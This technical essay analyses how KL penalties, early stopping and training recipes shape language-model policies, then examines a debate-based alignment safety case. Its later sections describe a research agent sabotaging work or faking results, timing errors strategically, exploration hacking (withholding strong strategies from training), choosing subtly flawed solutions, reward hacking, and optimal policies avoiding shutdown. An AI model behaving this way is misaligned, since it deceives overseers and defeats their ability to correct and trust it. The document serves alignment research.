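Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect of their method to early stopping. During training, both responses in many pairs become less likely and the weights on those pairs shrink, so fewer and fewer pairs affect the policy. With a small β, the KL divergence levelled off at about 30 nats without anyone checking a validation set. They formally explain the effect by showing that the method ignores responses the reference model cannot produce, but this hardly applies to language models, which give nearly every response some probability. The shrinking weights are a more convincing explanation. If that explanation is right, the method reduces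 the need for early stopping because the loss changes the policy less as training continues.

### What sets the distance from the reference model

A calculation for one pair with one label shows how β combines with the length of training. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the gap h directly, with learning rate η. After n small steps,

e^(βh) + βh = 1 + β²ηn.

| Learning rate × steps | Gap at β = 0.1 | Gap at β = 1 |
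|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 11.5 |

Early on, the larger β moves the policy further from the reference model, the opposite of what a penalty does, because β also multiplies the gradient. Later the larger β keeps the policy closer, but the gap keeps growing at both values, by about 2.3/β for each tenfold increase in training. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients by their recent size, remove much of the early effect and speed up the later growth.

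β still matters in real runs. With one pass and a fixed learning rate, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the final KL divergence clearly depended on it. In the χPO experiment, raising β from 0.005 to 0.05 lifted DPO's win rate after one pass from 14.7% to 55.8%. But three more passes at β = 0.05 then cost 18 points. In the derivation, β alone determines how far the policy moves. In practice the number of passes and the learning rate do much of that work, and they can undo a sensible choice of β.

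The choice of checkpoint also matters, and training statistics are a poor way to make it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a DPO model's win rate and either its loss or how accurately its implied rewards ranked the pairs. A developer who stopped when the loss stopped improving could easily miss the best model. To find it, the developer has to generate responses at several checkpoints and have people or another model judge them, so the judge's mistakes can affect which policy the developer keeps.

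## What published training recipes do

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually fix the number of steps or passes over the data in advance, or keep the checkpoint that scores highest in human evaluations or on a benchmark. Early recipes also added a KL penalty. Many recipes that train on verifiable rewards have since dropped it, so only the choice of when to stop limits how far the policy moves from the initial model.

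### From a target distance to a fixed coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues held the KL divergence at a target, 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, with a controller that adjusted β at each update:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

With a target of 10 nats, a divergence of 11 raises the KL coefficient β by 1%. A divergence of 12 or more raises it by 2%, the largest change the controller allows, so doubling β takes about 35 updates. Because the controller adjusts β to hold the divergence near the target, a policy trained on a poor reward model ends up as far from its starting point as one trained on a good one.

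For summaries, the team instead fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They also kept collecting labels during their main summarisation runs and retrained the reward model 19 times, so there was no single objective for the policy to converge on.

Controllers that adjust the KL penalty during training have also caused problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes PPO runs in which the reward began to fall partway through because the policy had moved so far from the reference model that the penalty outweighed the reward. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a controller and still discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20. It reports that larger values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

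For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fixed the KL coefficient β at 0.02 and trained on 256,000 responses in batches of 512, which makes 500 rounds of sampling. They tried several learning rates and kept the checkpoints that human raters scored highest, whether or not the objective had levelled off.

They also varied β and had people rate the results. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. This is good evidence that a penalty helped in their setting, but an unpenalised run might have done as well if the team had stopped it sooner.

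The KL penalty did not stop early policies from getting worse on standard language benchmarks. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even increasing β a hundredfold did not fully reverse the decline. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the run worked better, probably because the penalty acts only on responses to the training prompts, which may not resemble the benchmarks. Even with the added text, scores on two reading-comprehension tests fell slightly below GPT-3's when training ran twice as long.

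*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most implementations had moved from controllers to a fixed KL coefficient by 2024. The study used β = 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which were expected to be harder to exploit. Training for up to three passes through the prompts brought no improvement over one pass and sometimes collapsed, so the study used one.

### Open recipes of 2025 and 2026

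*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers two models. The developers trained the first, R1-Zero, on mathematics, code and logic problems, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. They set the KL coefficient β to 0.001 and trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the questions. Every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer applied to distance from the original model.

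GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the coefficient even smaller in effect. On a question that the policy answers correctly half the time, the division doubles a pass-or-fail reward, so β = 0.001 has the same effect as 0.0005 on the undivided reward. At that value, the exact optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e²⁰⁰⁰, so the optimal policy would almost never be wrong on a question that the reference model can answer at all. A penalty this weak can slow the policy's movement away from the reference model, but the point where it would balance the reward is too far away to matter in training.

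For R1, the developers added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. The developers found that more steps with those rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. They kept most settings from an earlier stage that used a small KL coefficient (β = 0.001), so the short schedule was probably a stronger safeguard than the KL penalty.

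By the time of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company had merged reasoning, agent tasks and preference training into one stage lasting thousands of steps. Rule-based checks scored the reasoning and agent tasks. For general requests, a reward model judged each response against criteria written for that prompt. The developers found that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics sometimes went better with a weak penalty or none. (DeepSeek has since described a successor in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).)

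The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, show a similar shift. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for a rerun of the OLMo 2 1B pipeline, which has a DPO stage on preference pairs followed by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The DPO stage ran for one pass with β = 5. This β is far above the usual values, but this version of DPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. For two 500-token responses, β = 5 is equivalent to 0.01 in ordinary DPO. The reinforcement learning stages used a KL coefficient of 0.01. For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers removed the KL term from reinforcement learning.

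| Recipe | Reward | KL penalty | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | Verifiable | 0.001, with a new reference model every 400 steps | 10,400 steps |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, last stage of R1 | Verifiable, then preference rewards as well | Apparently 0.001 | 1,700 steps, with preference rewards in the last 400 |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Verifiable and model-judged together | Varies by domain; weak or absent for mathematics | Clipping; discards some outdated responses |
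| OLMo 2 1B rerun, DPO | Preference pairs | β = 5, with length normalisation | One pass, 2,905 updates |
| OLMo 2 1B rerun, reinforcement learning | Verifiable | 0.01 | 2,604 steps per stage |
| *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning | Verifiable, including general tasks | None | Clipping with a raised upper limit |

Most of these recipes limit preference training with a KL penalty, a short schedule or both. DeepSeek-V3.2 makes preference training harder to treat separately because it merges it with training on verifiable rewards. The same network learns from both kinds of reward at once, so a large change on mathematics can also alter its answers to general requests.

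### Why reasoning recipes drop the penalty

The main argument is that an answer-checking program is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. DeepSeek's developers said they kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale runs. If a high score nearly always means a correct answer, there is less reason to keep the policy near text on which a reward model is reliable.

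Developers also want the policy to move far from the starting model. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. A strong KL penalty would have worked against these changes. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO's developers dropped the penalty to let the model explore and to save memory. The penalty requires keeping a second model loaded to compute its probabilities for every response.

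The Olmo 3 developers say that removing the KL term is common practice, and that it allows less restricted updates without leading to overoptimisation or unstable training. That describes their experience with their own data and algorithm, and other teams have had different results. In the ARMOR experiments, for example, accuracy under DAPO peaked and then fell.

Training on a checkable reward can also change anything the reward does not check. R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, even though training included a small KL penalty. For R1, instead of strengthening the penalty, the developers started from examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the right language, accepting a slight loss in performance. The language reward addresses the mixing, but developers have to notice a side effect before they can write a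 reward against it. A KL penalty discourages every kind of drift to some degree, including side effects no one has noticed.

### What holds the policy back without a penalty

Recipes that drop the KL penalty still have clipping, small learning rates and a limited number of steps. Clipping compares the new policy with the one that produced the current batch of responses, not with the original model. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools while reasoning, sets the KL coefficient to zero and describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, but clipping cannot do that over a long run. InstructGPT's clipping setting of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 20% on one batch. If every batch brought a 20% rise, a token that started at one in 10,000 could become nearly certain after about 50 batches.

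Some recipes clip very loosely. The developers of R1 set the clipping parameter to 10 in the first stage, which preserves the incentive to raise a token's probability until it has grown elevenfold and doesn't limit reductions at all. They chose this value because lower ones cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, though higher ones could make training unstable. Olmo 3's recipe raises only the upper limit, and only slightly, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.

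Other safeguards deal with outdated samples. To save time, developers often generate a large batch of responses and make several updates from it, so the later updates use responses from an older policy. DeepSeek-V3.2's training excludes a response if it scored below its group's average and has become much less likely under the current policy. Olmo 3's training uses capped weights in the loss to correct for differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

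These measures control the speed or noise of training, as does the Kimi update, which penalises movement from the current policy. None of them pulls the policy back towards its starting point, so its total distance from that point can keep growing as long as training continues. The number of steps therefore matters more in a recipe without a reference penalty.

### The penalty in the formula and in the code

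A recipe's stated β can also mislead because, as Shah and colleagues showed, the code may optimise a different objective. The cause lies in how developers estimate the KL divergence from samples. Write u for the policy's probability of a sampled token divided by the reference model's. The common estimators are

K1 = log u

K2 = ½(log u)²

K3 = 1/u − 1 + log u.

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence over the policy's own samples. K3 equals K1 plus a term, 1/u − 1, whose average is zero. K3 is meant to be less noisy, but that depends on the two models being close. In the two-response example where the policy moves from 50% to 90% for A, both estimators average 0.37 nats, and K3 is slightly noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.67 against 0.66 for K1.

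A good estimate of the divergence may not give the right gradient. InstructGPT subtracts K1 from the reward, so the policy-gradient formula treats it like the rest of the reward. GRPO puts K3 in the loss, where the software differentiates the estimator but does not account for how changing the policy changes which responses it samples. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the options by the coefficient each puts on the gradient of log π. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct coefficient, log u, and so does K2 in the loss if the samples come from the current policy. K3 in the loss gives 1 − 1/u, which is close to log u only when u is near 1.

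| Probability relative to the reference model | Correct coefficient | K3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times as high | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

A positive coefficient pushes a token's probability down, and a negative one pushes it up. K3 in the loss therefore strongly raises the probability of tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing, but for tokens that have become more likely, the coefficient never exceeds 1.

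Putting K3 in the loss changes the optimum. If each response is treated as a single choice, training settles where r(y) − β(1 − π_ref(y)/π(y)) is the same for every response. This is the optimum under the forward KL divergence, as GX-Chen and colleagues suspected. In the earlier worst case at β = 0.1, where only the one-in-a-million harmful output earns a reward, that output's probability at the optimum is 2.2% under the intended penalty and 90% with K3 in the loss.

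The error is smaller when a change is spread across the many tokens of a real response. If an output becomes a million times more likely through equal changes to 100 tokens, the coefficient on each token is 0.129 when it should be 0.138. If the whole change falls on one token, the coefficient is 1 when it should be 13.8. The pull is therefore weakest against changes concentrated in a single word, such as the one that decides whether a response refuses or complies.

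Shah and colleagues tested the KL estimators K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. K3 in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every β tested. K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty, and several runs with it became unstable. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

K1 in the reward produced better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. But the same β does not mean the same penalty strength in both cases, and accuracy also rose when the team lowered β, so some of the advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty. K3 in the loss kept KL(π_ref‖π) lower, as expected if it acts like a forward penalty.

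These results also help explain why some recipes include a KL penalty and others don't. On a code-reasoning task with fresh samples, the run without a penalty did best. When the policy learned from responses generated by versions of itself several updates old, as often happens in large training systems to save time, runs without a penalty became unstable, and both of the sound penalty configurations stabilized them. A team's choice may therefore depend as much on its infrastructure as on how far it trusts the reward.

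Samples generated by an earlier version of the policy add another error. Liu and colleagues point out that code with the penalty in the loss usually omits the importance sampling that would correct for this. DeepSeek-V3.2 includes it, multiplying K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample. This ratio also restores the missing part of the gradient, because it changes with the current policy. The correction works token by token, so it ignores how an early token affects the penalty on later ones. DeepSeek's developers added it because the uncorrected version gave huge weights to tokens that the policy had nearly stopped producing, and the resulting noise destabilised training.

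Other teams have switched to K2. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL, which periodically resets its reference model, uses K2 in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) does the same for models that do not write strictly from left to right. The team has to compute the ratio for a whole response at once, which can make the exponential in K3 enormous.

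The R1 recipe of January 2025 used the uncorrected K3 loss, so putting its stated β of 0.001 into the formula for the tilted distribution would give the wrong target.

### Why recipes cannot show what causes what

Coefficients from different recipes are hard to compare even when the code is right. In the OLMo 2 rerun, the reward was ten times the checker's score. The factor of ten cancels if the code divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, but if the code only subtracts the average, the penalty is a tenth as strong as the coefficient of 0.01 suggests. Readers also can't tell from a coefficient or a step count how far the policy moved. The developer would have to report the final KL divergence from the original model.

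Developers also change many things at once. Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty, raised the upper clipping limit, stopped dividing by the standard deviation, and extended verifiable rewards to general tasks. If the resulting model is better than OLMo 2, that doesn't show that removing the penalty helped. Published recipes also omit most failures, because a team whose unpenalised run collapsed would probably have restored the penalty or changed something else before releasing a model.

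Published recipes cover few of the most capable models. OpenAI published InstructGPT's KL coefficient, batch size and learning rates in 2022, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not generally release such details for their current models. Outsiders do not know whether those companies use a reference penalty, how often they reset the reference model, or what makes them end a run. The open recipes show that training with a tiny penalty or none can produce successful models, but they are weak evidence about how any particular closed model came to behave as it does.

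## Safety arguments that assume training converges

Some safety arguments are about what a system would do if training reached an optimum or, when two models train against each other, an equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing its own policy. Developers seldom train a model that far, so anyone who relies on such an argument needs a reason to think the finished model is close enough to that point for the argument to hold.

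Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work through one such argument in detail in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Most of them were at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds safety research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

### A safety case built on debate

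In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge, or a model of one, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty is the best way to win even when the judge could not have answered the question alone.

The sketch is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. A second version of the model then debates the paper several times. The developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

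The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues call this kind of argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. In its 2025 research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team defines these guarantees as proofs that a system will meet a specification if training has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The proof applies in the limit, so the developer needs separate evidence that training gets near it.

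The second claim compares debate with a hypothetical process, too large to run, that would spell out every argument and counterargument and have a judge examine them all. The claim holds if that process usually finds the truth, debate reaches nearly the same answers, and the judges make no large systematic errors. It also requires that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find in a feasible amount of time.

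For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and argue that sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make in one session. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the agent will make ten or more in about one session in ten million. But an agent that chose when to err could make ten errors in a tenth of its sessions and none in the rest, with the same average error rate. Resetting the data centre would not prevent this, because the agent could decide at random at the start of each session whether to make the errors in that session. The alignment team's agenda describes strategic control over the remaining errors as the worst case for safety.

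### The evidence for equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three subclaims. The equilibrium is between policies, so it covers how the two models would play every debate, not just one.

| Subclaim | Evidence offered | Gaps the authors admit |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient models exist that play an approximate global equilibrium | A proof for the chosen protocol, in which one debater needs only a polynomial factor more compute than the other | Nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can produce the debaters |
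| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable | Little experimental data on whether training reliably gets there |
| That local equilibrium is approximately global | Fast algorithms for games small enough to write out in a table | Debate is not such a game, training could stop at a local optimum, and nobody can yet rule out exploration hacking |

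In exploration hacking, a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way training could settle on the wrong equilibrium, but they call this view "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank.

They would like *exploration guarantees*, which are evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. One idea is to keep training one debater while holding the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Another is to sample many responses from a trusted model and see how much reward the best one earns. They do not know how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the same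 programme, Pfau also treats blocking exploration hacking as part of knowing that a model has converged.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines a safety case that its authors do not think anyone can turn into a strong argument with current techniques. In the forum version, they add that they "aren't confident that the holes can be patched".

A critic in the online discussion doubted that a developer would see returns level off, because debaters would probably keep improving with more reinforcement learning. The developer would then need another way to decide how much training was enough. This seems a fair objection to the evidence for the second subclaim. A KL penalty causes the opposite problem, because returns can level off while much better strategies remain unused.

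### What a KL penalty leaves unlearned

Buhl and colleagues do not specify a training method or work out how a KL penalty would affect their first claim. The calculation from the penalised objective is fairly short, at least for a single model with fixed rewards.

Let p be the total probability that the reference model gives to the highest-scoring responses, and let r_max be their reward. One possible policy is the reference model with all other responses filtered out. It earns r_max, and its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/p). The tilted distribution π* maximises the penalised objective, so it must do at least as well:

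E_π*[r] − β KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ r_max − β log(1/p).

Dropping the KL term on the left, which is never negative, and rearranging gives

r_max − E_π*[r] ≤ β log(1/p).

With β = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁴, the tilted distribution falls short of the maximum reward by at most 0.05 × 9.21, or 0.46. How much it actually loses depends on the other responses. If they all score g points lower than the best ones, the best ones have a probability of

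p e^(g/β) / (p e^(g/β) + 1 − p).

| Lead of the best responses, g | Their probability under π* | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07% | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 0.37 | 14% | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 69% | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 94% | 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 99.998% | 0.00002 |

A lead of 0.37 is close to the worst case. The loss cannot exceed 0.32 even if the other responses have different scores, because it is a ratio of two averages over those responses, and such a ratio is largest when they all have the same, least favourable score. The bound of 0.46 is therefore valid but somewhat loose.

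Under the KL penalty, the model mostly doesn't learn rare answers that score somewhat better than the common ones. This is a difficulty for debate, which is meant to help with questions where the common answer may be wrong. In a debate scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a lead of 0.37 in average score would mean winning 87% of the time instead of 50%.

For short answers, a smaller β solves most of the problem. At β = 0.001, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the bound for a one-in-10,000 answer is only 0.009. Long arguments are harder. The same derivation works for any comparison policy μ:

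E_μ[r] − E_π*[r] ≤ β KL(μ‖π_ref).

If a winning strategy differs from the reference model by 0.5 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 500 nats. Even at β = 0.001, the bound (β times the divergence) is 0.5, the most a debater could gain over an even contest.

The gradient of the penalised objective is zero at the tilted distribution, so training would level off there even if the policy could still gain 0.32 points of reward. A developer who looked only for diminishing returns would find the evidence needed for the safety case. A run that stops early may not even have reached the tilted distribution.

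### When both players have a penalty

In a game, each player's reward depends on what the other does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Munos and colleagues, analyses a game that is simpler than debate. Two policies respond to the same prompt, and each tries to give the response that a preference model favours. Writing P(π₁ ≻ π₂) for the probability that the model prefers the first policy's response, the first policy tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

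P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁‖π_ref) + β KL(π₂‖π_ref).

This game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. For conversations with several turns, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the equilibrium policy has the same set of possible responses as the reference model.

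The single-model bound also holds in this game. If the opponent plays the equilibrium policy π*, each response has a fixed chance of beating π*, which acts as its reward. The best policy under the penalty tilts the reference policy towards responses with a higher chance of winning, and at equilibrium that policy is π* itself. A player who ignored the penalty and switched to the best responses could therefore raise its win rate above 50% by at most β log(1/p), where p is the probability of those responses under the reference policy.

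Suppose the reference model gives a particular rebuttal once in 10,000 attempts, the rebuttal beats every other response 87% of the time, and the other responses are evenly matched. The rebuttal's win rate is then 37 percentage points higher than theirs against any opponent. With the KL penalty at β = 0.05, the equilibrium policy uses the rebuttal 14% of the time, as in the table, and a player who always used it would beat that policy in 82% of contests. Without the penalty, the only equilibrium is to use the rebuttal every time. Even perfect training on the penalised game can therefore end far from an equilibrium of the original game.

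In debate, if the two debaters have different roles and each has a penalty, the bound still limits what either could gain by changing its own policy alone. But the protocol behind the safety case aims for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one debater commits to a policy and the other replies to it. The bound covers the debater who replies but does not automatically cover the leader, because the leader's best policy depends on how the other's penalised reply would change in response.

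The agent may still be honest if the first claim fails. The penalty suppresses rare deceptive arguments as well as rare honest rebuttals, and might even reduce the error rate if the reference model is mostly honest. The developer would need to show this directly, because the second claim covers only policies close to an equilibrium of the original game.

### Newer protocols and a reply from learning theory

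Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, a protocol that was still unpublished when they last revised the sketch on 8 May 2025. In this protocol, one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents the protocol, recommends training the debaters to converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the first debater, and says that the full safety case still has many other gaps.

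*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that depends less on both debaters converging. One debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the other debater, Bob, objects that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in individual subclaims, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random for the next round, and a person judges the final subclaim.

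Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support, which is at least a quarter of those she counted. If Bob randomly picks a paper she counted, he therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the result, and Bob can object.

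Honest play is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it works whatever the other side does. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, because a linear program gives the probability with which he should pick each one. A developer could probably run Bob's part as ordinary software, so that only Alice would need training. The protocol works only for claims that people can split in a stable way, and the guarantee assumes the final human judgement is right. Li and colleagues say that dominant strategies are much easier to train for than Stackelberg equilibria, but their results are all theorems, so they haven't tested this in training.

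With a KL penalty, the amount of extra reward for honesty matters even when honesty is the dominant strategy. Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim can shrink fourfold at each level, so after five levels a dishonest Alice may lose only one debate in 1,024. If an honest Alice always wins, she earns only about 0.001 points more on average than a dishonest one. At β = 0.05, that difference raises the odds of an honest answer by only 2%. If the developer instead rewarded Alice only for surviving 5,120 separate runs on the same claim, an honest Alice would earn 0.99 points more, and the odds of an honest answer would rise about 400-million-fold. Li and colleagues repeat the protocol to make detection reliable, but a developer using a KL penalty would also need the repetition to make the reward difference large enough for training to strongly favor honesty.

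*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that earlier theory has mostly analysed the game and ignored the training. A winning strategy may exist that the debaters cannot find. In their model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides and have to learn it from one verdict per question. The paper constructs problems that adversarial debaters can never learn but that cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes.

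Wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate harm. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues describe a problem that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training. The theorem from Lechner and colleagues does not contradict this, because it assumes that wrong verdicts can come at the worst moments, but it means that a low error rate among judges is not enough by itself. These worst-case constructions do not show that debates between language models fail in practice.

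### Choices the reward leaves open

A model can also cause harm while earning full reward. A programming task may have thousands of correct solutions, and a misaligned model could keep choosing the ones that make a later attack easier. UK AISI's alignment team calls methods that would prevent this *unexploitable search* and discussed the problem in a 2025 forum post.

One approach is to reward randomness, so that the model samples every good solution in proportion to its reward. At the exact optimum, the model would have no hidden choice to make. The team did not think this was enough, because it expected that computing the optimum would be infeasible in most cases, so a safety argument could not rely on its properties. Short of the optimum, a model can raise its measured randomness in useless ways, such as varying the variable names in its code.

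A KL penalty has the same weakness. The tilted distribution keeps the reference model's ratios between solutions with equal reward, so at the exact optimum the model again cannot choose among them. But suppose one in 1,000 of those solutions contains a subtle security flaw. A policy that gave only flawed solutions would lose β log 1,000 on the penalised objective, which is 0.35 points at β = 0.05 but only 0.007 at β = 0.001. A real training run could easily fail to correct a loss that small. A large β discourages this behaviour but also prevents the model from learning rare good answers.

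The team proposed a game instead. An opponent secretly picks a test for some suspicious feature. If the model's output has that feature, the opponent wins by producing an output that lacks it and scores about as well. With unlimited computing power and pass-or-fail rewards, the model at equilibrium again chooses uniformly among the best outputs. The team hoped the game would behave better than a bonus for randomness when the players have limited computing power, but said this was not yet clear.

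Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in the discussion for a KL penalty with a different reference model, one trained to imitate people. People would take over partway through an AI's work and continue it as effectively and safely as possible. Developers would train the reference model on these continuations and penalise the AI for departing from it. He thought this would discourage actions that look highly unusual to humans, which are probably more likely to be harmful. He was less keen on using a base model as the reference, since it might be scheming or much less capable than a person.

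The team replied that Greenblatt's method becomes a bottleneck once AI systems are more capable than people, and that it needs a supply of new human work during training. The safety case concerns automated AI research, where the team did not want to assume that people would be capable enough or that access to them would be cheap. If both were true, the team could imagine preferring Greenblatt's method. It also wanted an experiment comparing the two methods. The research agenda lists reinforcement learning with KL regularisation among the methods to test.

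Greenblatt's proposal is practical for a developer who cannot show convergence, because anyone with access to both models can estimate the finished policy's divergence from its reference. The estimate gives little information about rare outputs, and a model that imitates people has its own flaws, so the proposal would reduce the risk but not provide the guarantee that the safety case needs.

### Arguments for danger that assume optimal policies

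Some well-known arguments that AI is dangerous also assume optimal policies. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between a finite number of states and receive rewards for being in them. They defined power as, roughly, the ability to achieve a range of goals, and proved that in many environments optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid being shut down. Their theorem covers only policies that are uniquely optimal for some reward function and discount rate, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains.

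For example, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and reach any one of three other outcomes. Across all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes, the highest reward requires staying on in three quarters of cases, so an optimal agent stays on in those cases.

Suppose the reference model accepts shutdown with probability 0.9997 and splits the remaining 0.0003 equally among the other outcomes. If one of those outcomes scores 0.3 points more than everything else, the optimal policy without a penalty always stays on, but the tilted distribution at β = 0.05 stays on only 4% of the time. With a lead of a full point, it almost always stays on. The penalty therefore weakens the argument when the gain from power is modest and the reference model rarely seeks power, but not when the gain is large.

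Later work relaxes the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) derives similar tendencies for any procedure that developers can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. This covers any procedure that chooses based only on the outcomes' expected utility. A tilted distribution also depends on the reference model's probabilities, so swapping the rewards of two outcomes may not swap how often the policy chooses them. The result would apply to it only where changes in reward can outweigh those probabilities. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that learned policies tend to seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

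Anyone who rejects the debate safety case because training does not converge should apply the same standard to warnings that assume convergence. But the failed assumption matters more for a safety case, which has to rule out unacceptable outcomes, so a gap in its first claim leaves the developer without an argument. A warning only has to make harm plausible, and an imperfectly optimised policy can still be harmful. For example, the reference model might seek power because it imitates people who do.

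### Possible repairs

A developer could lower β as training goes on. A β of about 0.001 keeps the loss on a one-in-10,000 answer below 0.01. But preference models are often most accurate near the reference model, which is one reason both *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) keep the KL penalty in their games. The safety case relies on a model of human judges, which probably has the same limitation. Lowering β would therefore support the first claim, that training reaches equilibrium, but weaken the second, that equilibrium means honesty.

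Removing the penalty can also reduce the variety of responses, which would be a real loss for open-ended research advice. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that the equilibrium of the unpenalised preference game can put nearly all its probability on one response that the majority prefers.

Alternatively, the developer could keep the penalty and base the safety argument on the penalised equilibrium. The preference game has only one such equilibrium, so the developer would know which one training had found, provided that the network could represent it and training reached it. The developer would still have to prove that this equilibrium is honest, and whether it is depends on the reference model. Suppose an honest answer beats a dishonest one 75% of the time. At β = 0.05, the equilibrium policy is honest 99.3% of the time if the reference model is honest half the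 time, but only 60% of the time if the reference model is honest 1% of the time. This approach therefore looks most promising where the reference model is already fairly reliable, whereas debate is supposed to help most where the reference model is unreliable.

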